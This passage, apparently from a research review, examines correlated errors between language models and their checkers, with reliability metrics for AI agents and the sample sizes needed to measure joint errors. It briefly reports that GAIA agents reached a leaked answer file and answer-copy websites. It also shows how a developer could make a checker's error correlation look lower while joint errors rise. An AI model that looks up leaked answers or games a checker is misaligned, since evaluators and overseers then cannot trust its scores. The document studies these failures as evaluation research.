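|---|---|---|
| Expected from the error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by error correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| **False agreement** | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes made fewer errors, but their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled statements, while the outputs were used without such training.

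Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30, and false agreement still fell by only about one percentage point. With another type of probe, false agreement did not fall at all.

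Choosing the least correlated pair of models could make checking worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, that pair had 12.8% false agreement, about twice the 6.3% of the best pair. The models in the least correlated pair were also less accurate.

### The consistency floor

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which statements are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without that knowledge. They call the result the consistency floor, because the true rate can't be lower. It takes four steps:

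1. Pair each statement with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For instance, Gorbett and colleagues pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger.
2. Ask both models about each statement separately.
3. Count the pairs for which both models accept both statements. Each model has contradicted itself, so both have accepted the false statement, whichever one it is.
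4. Divide this count by the number of pairs.

In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the consistency floor is 6%.

The floor doesn't include the other four errors. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", neither has contradicted itself, and their answers look the same as those of two models that agree on a true statement. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on that pair would turn the error into a correct judgement without changing the models' answers, so any count based only on those answers would be the same in both cases.

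An upper limit on false agreement is possible but seldom useful. Suppose both models in the example accept only the true statement in 70 other pairs. Someone without an answer key would see 80 pairs in which both models accept the same statement, and could conclude only that false agreement is between 6% and 80%.

The floor also works worst for consistent models. It detected 71–98% of the outputs' false agreement, depending on the dataset, before Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the tendency to say yes, and 30–78% afterward. For mass-mean probes trained on both statements of each pair, the range was 5–77%. A floor of zero may therefore mean that two models share no errors, or that they make the same errors consistently.

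An operator who wants to use the floor also has to write the opposite of each statement. If both statements in a pair are false, or both are true, the floor no longer guarantees anything. "The meeting is on Monday" and "The meeting is on Tuesday" would not work as a pair, because both would be false if the meeting were on Friday.

### Looking for the errors that remain

The floor shows that shared errors exist but can't identify the consistent ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' internal activity. It takes the statements that both probes accept and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. The researchers compared the detector with a simpler score, the margin, which needs no extra training. For each statement, the margin uses the less certain of the two probes, and it ranks the statement as more suspicious the closer that probe came to rejecting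 it.

| Method | AUROC, mass-mean probes | AUROC, logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector trained on the other four datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Margin | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector worked best on Geometry of Truth, a collection of simple factual statements. A reviewer who checked the 10% of accepted statements that the detector ranked as most suspicious would have found 78% of the false agreements. Training the detector on the other datasets instead reduced this share to 38%. For some pairs of models, the detector trained this way ranked true statements as more suspicious than false ones, with an AUROC as low as 0.11.

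An operator who needs a checker usually has no answer key for the task, so the lower two rows are the relevant ones. In those rows, the margin did better than the transferred detector with both types of probe, although the probes still need labelled statements from somewhere.

A detector using only the better of two models' activity found shared errors slightly better than one using both. Logistic probes, which were more accurate than mass-mean probes, worked best. They were trained only to tell true statements from false ones, and reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the errors that the mass-mean probes shared.

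### An accurate checker or a different one

These results suggest that an accurate checker may matter more than a different one. How far that holds depends on how often the models are wrong. The following figures use the formula for the joint error rate. They start from two checkers with equal error rates on false statements and an error correlation of 0.36:

| | Each accepts 20% of false statements | Each accepts 2% |
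|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of false agreement | 9.8% | 0.75% |
| Correlation falls to 0.26 | 8.2% | 0.55% |
| One checker makes a quarter fewer errors | 8.1% | 0.64% |

Lowering the correlation by 0.1 prevents about as many joint errors as removing a quarter of one checker's errors when the error rate is 20%, and nearly half of them when it is 2%. The effect is larger at 2% because correlation causes almost all the joint errors of accurate models. The models that Gorbett and colleagues tested were closer to the 20% case, so their result may understate the benefit of using a different checker for today's best models. It will also understate that benefit if switching models lowers the correlation by more than 0.1.

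Their models judged fixed statements, and difference seems to matter more when a checker reads another model's solution. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing solutions until the checker accepted one:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted solutions that are right} - \text{share of all solutions that are right}$$

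Two equally accurate checkers can produce different gains. Suppose 60% of solutions are right. A checker that accepts every right solution and half of the wrong ones is correct 80% of the time, and 75% of the solutions it accepts are right. A checker that rejects every wrong solution and a third of the right ones is also correct 80% of the time, but all the solutions it accepts are right.

Gains from checking were largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when a model checked itself. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong ones it accepted. Part of the advantage of checking across families may arise because the other models in the strongest models' families were also strong, so they left fewer errors to catch than the weaker models in other families.

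A small experiment could not separate the benefit of using a different reviewer from that of using a better one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Opus in a new session. Two Opus reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could have come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than Opus.

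Using a different kind of system to check a model may not make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, another type of automated judge, and found correlated errors across the two types. Adding more judges has the same limitation. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

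A model that answers accurately may still be a poor checker. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading hints to questions, such as a remark that most people had chosen a particular wrong answer. With that hint, Kimi-K2.5 got 87.5% right when it answered alone, the best result of nine models. When it read Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning before giving the final answer, it got only 40% right. GPT-4o got 88.7% right in the same role, but it made Qwen's results slightly worse when the hint was instead the user's own opinion. An operator therefore has to test a checker on the model it will check and under the conditions it will work in, including whether it sees the other model's reasoning.

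## Which figures to report beside accuracy

The figures an operator needs depend on whether it uses one model, adds a checker, or combines a pool of models. The figures below are few enough to publish beside an accuracy score.

| Use | Figure | Decision it informs | Data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | Error rate by topic | Which topics to send elsewhere | Topic labels and enough questions per topic | Weak spots that no label covers stay hidden |
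| | Questions wrong on every run, and on only some | Whether asking again would help | Several runs of every question | With few runs, a frequent error can look permanent |
| | Calibration by topic | Whether to rely on the stated probability | Confidence for every answer, and hundreds of answers per topic | A model that always states its average accuracy looks perfect |
| | Discrimination by topic | Whether confidence can pick the answers to check | Confidence for every answer, and enough errors per topic | A good score can hide errors made with full confidence |
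| Model with a checker | Joint error rate | Whether the pair is reliable enough | Both models' results on the same questions | Faulty answer keys raise it |
| | Same-answer errors | How many errors a comparison of answers would miss | The answers, not only the marks | It says little about a checker that reads the first model's answer |
| Pool of models | All-wrong rate | Whether choosing among the models could beat the best one | Every model's results on the same questions | Lucky guesses lower it |
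| | Effective number of votes | Whether another judge is worth paying for | Every model's results on the same questions | Extra random errors raise it |

Five runs are often too few to tell a permanent error from a frequent one. A model that fails a question 80% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time.

A pool of models can have a low all-wrong rate and still give poor answers by majority vote. In the Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

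The effective number of votes applies only to the panel and test it was measured on. On RewardBench, Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten downloadable judges on the same benchmark and found 3.5, because their average error correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for Kohli's judges. In both panels, most of the judges added little. On MNLI, five of Kohli's judges were worth 1.96 votes, and all nine were worth 2.18.

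### Twelve metrics for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested a larger set of figures on AI agents. They borrowed its structure from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers check whether a system behaves the same way every time, withstands disturbances, fails predictably and limits the damage.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents can change bookings and issue refunds.

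Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of tools and data. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model searched the record for broken rules. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, which run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range, 15 agents |
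|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on repeated attempts | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Choice of actions | Similar mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Similar sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Similar cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Share kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
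| | Prompts | Share kept when the wording changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus expected calibration error | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | AUROC | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier metric. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Smaller models were often at least as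 consistent as larger ones.

The overall score is hard to compare with accuracy. The agent with 17% accuracy scored 0.69, partly because an agent that fails nearly everything is consistent and has little accuracy left to lose when conditions change. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their early results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years, though they expect each further step to be harder.

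The separate metrics are more useful. The most accurate agent, at 80%, had an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence barely helped in choosing which results to check. Its Brier metric was 0.81, below the 0.84 it would have scored by stating 80% confidence every time. The next two most accurate agents also scored lower than they would have by always stating their average accuracy.

Outcome consistency for a task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one of five differs, and 0 if they split evenly. An earlier formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent. The researchers corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

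The new formula is slightly generous when there are few runs. If an agent's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes $K$ attempts, its expected score is

$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

An agent that succeeds half the time at random would average a consistency score of 0.2 over five attempts, not 0. Consistency scores from tests with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average that gives an agent's overall score, because the worst harm comes from rare events. They treat it as a condition an agent must meet whatever its other scores. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that does catastrophic damage on 1% of tasks and breaks no rule on the rest scores $1 - 0.01 \times 1 = 0.99$. Including that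 in the average would raise its overall score.

Even on its own, the safety score can hide the worst cases. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits fewer but more severe violations. The paper's counts of violations at each severity level distinguish the two agents.

All twelve metrics score one agent at a time, so none shows whether two agents fail on the same tasks. The 15 agents attempted the same tasks, so someone with the full records could calculate this, but τ-bench would be too small to give a useful answer. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors, and two agents that each failed 20% of those 26 would both fail about one of them by chance.

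### How many questions a joint error rate needs

If two models each have an error rate of 5% and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.25% of questions. An evaluator needs about 4,000 questions to expect ten joint errors. Observing ten gives only a rough estimate of the joint error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12% to 0.46%.

| Error rate of each model | Questions for ten joint errors if independent | Questions if the error correlation is 0.3 |
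|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 270 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 600 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 3,300 |

Detecting that two models fail together is much easier than showing that they don't. If each model gets 5% of 1,000 questions wrong, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors would produce about 17 joint errors, compared with two or three if the errors were independent.

If a test of $n$ questions finds no joint errors, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because a rate of $3/n$ would produce no joint errors about 5% of the time. An operator who can tolerate one joint error in 100,000 questions would therefore need a test of 300,000 questions with no joint errors.

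The all-wrong rate for a pool of models is also uncertain when the test is small. Chen's rate of zero on multiple-choice GPQA comes from only 130 questions, so its 95% confidence interval reaches about 3%. The programming test had 63 tasks, and the interval around its rate of 7.9% runs from 2.6% to 17.6%.

The required sample is even larger when reviewers miss some violations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) considers how many records of agents' work a team must read, without finding a violation, to conclude that fewer than 5% contain one. Perfect reviewers would need to read about 59. Reviewers who miss half of the violations would need to read about 119, because each record then has only a 2.5% chance of revealing one.

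Running the same questions again adds less information than running new ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven models judge 250 items repeatedly, and each model's judgements of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting. If that correlation were 0.8, running 100 questions 40 times each would give 4,000 results but only as much information as about 124 independent questions.

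The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its report AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Running the model more times on the same questions makes both estimates more precise, but only adding questions can reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on questions the test left out.

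*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that engineers of automated vehicles have several models of dependent failures but also struggle to estimate the dependence from rare events. Its method assigns a failure rate of one per 2,000 hours to a lane-keeping system that has run for 2,000 hours without failing. But if two systems have both run that long without failing, their records can't show whether they tend to fail together.

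Testing on harder questions produces more joint errors, but evaluators must then weight the results by how often each kind of question comes up in real use. Otherwise, they will greatly overestimate the joint error rate.

### Nearly solved tests and faulty answer keys

Nearly solved benchmarks leave few errors to compare. In one analysis, Tieman and Markou included only groups of models with at least 30 usable questions. They had to leave out GSM8K, the school mathematics test, because too few groups met this requirement.

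Many of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined 15 benchmark subsets and found that in GSM8K and three others, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions was larger than the error rate reported for leading models.

A wrong answer key does little harm to a ranking, because it affects every model. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests how well models understand the speed and memory use of programs, found that few models changed places even with about 15% of its labels wrong. But faulty keys inflate the joint error rate and the error correlation, as well as the agreement on wrong answers. Suppose two models with independent errors are each truly wrong on 1% of questions, and the key is wrong on another 2%:

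| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 1% | about 3% |
| Joint error rate | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Error correlation | 0 | about 0.66 |

Using models to find faulty labels is cheaper than having experts re-mark the joint errors, but mistakes the models share can be counted as faults in the labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) therefore chose two models with uncorrelated errors to estimate label errors in image collections derived from ImageNet. It checked whether the label matched the models' answer on pictures where they agreed. The estimated error rates were 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's own.

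Faulty answer keys distort calibration too. Rabanser and colleagues removed τ-bench's faulty tasks and found that agents then looked better calibrated. An agent that solves a task with high confidence appears overconfident if its correct solution is marked wrong.

Leaked answers can make joint errors look rarer than they are. Researchers at Princeton University found that GAIA agents had access to a file containing the answers and often went straight to websites with copies of them. Two agents that both look up an answer will both be right, even on a task they would otherwise both fail. The researchers cleaned the file and blocked common sites before producing the final scores.

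### Publishing results for every question

Readers cannot calculate a joint error rate from two published accuracy scores. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues called on AI researchers to publish results for individual questions. Starting from their work, *EvalCards* (2025) reviewed 68 papers on poor reporting of evaluations, its consequences or possible remedies.

Archives such as OpenEval have since made some of this data available. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score by default, wherever law and ethics allow.

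One objection is that developers could then train on the questions. An evaluator can avoid this, and still let others measure joint errors, by publishing a code for each question, its topic, and every model's mark and chosen option, but not the question itself. Chen's records for 67 models, which contain results but not the questions' wording, were enough to calculate the all-wrong rate but not to train a router.

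### Real use and the temptation to tune the figures

Results from a benchmark may not carry over to real use, even with the same model. According to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when Princeton changed the software around the model. After also correcting some grading errors, Princeton declared the benchmark solved. An error table from the old software would have poorly predicted the new system's failures. Pan and colleagues therefore want operators to document every change to a model, prompt or tool and retest whatever it affects.

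Operators can also measure joint errors while the models are in use, but complaints will reveal only some of them. They would get a better estimate by having a person check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. Pan and colleagues add that calculating a failure rate requires a record of how many tasks the system handled, as well as a count of failures.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying problems. Error correlation is easy to manipulate. Suppose a model and its checker each have an error rate of 5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The developer then makes the checker give random wrong answers to some questions it used to get right:

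| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Error correlation | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Effective number of votes | 1.54 | 1.66 |
| Joint error rate | 1.68% | 1.85% |

Two models' errors can become less correlated even as both models are wrong together more often, so a developer who reports a low correlation should also report the joint error rate.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. This stops developers from training on the test, but it would not expose the checker in the example, whose errors are random on any question.

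### What evaluators and standards bodies ask for

Official guidance has begun to cover more than a single accuracy score. NIST used 22 models and three benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate each question's difficulty and identify the sources of variation in results. In early 2026 it also sought comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability* responded, presenting the findings on agents as directly relevant to the guide. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of evaluators, refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues for advice on agent reliability.

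*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes general principles of disclosure. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes comparing results with baselines, reporting sensitivity analyses and describing disputes over interpretation. An evaluator could likewise report a joint error rate beside the rate expected if the models' errors were independent.

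An operator choosing between current models may have to measure their joint errors itself, because published figures soon go out of date. Running the models can be inexpensive if a test with an answer key already exists. Chen's reported experiments, which covered up to 67 models, cost about $270 in usage fees, or about $560 including exploratory and discarded runs.
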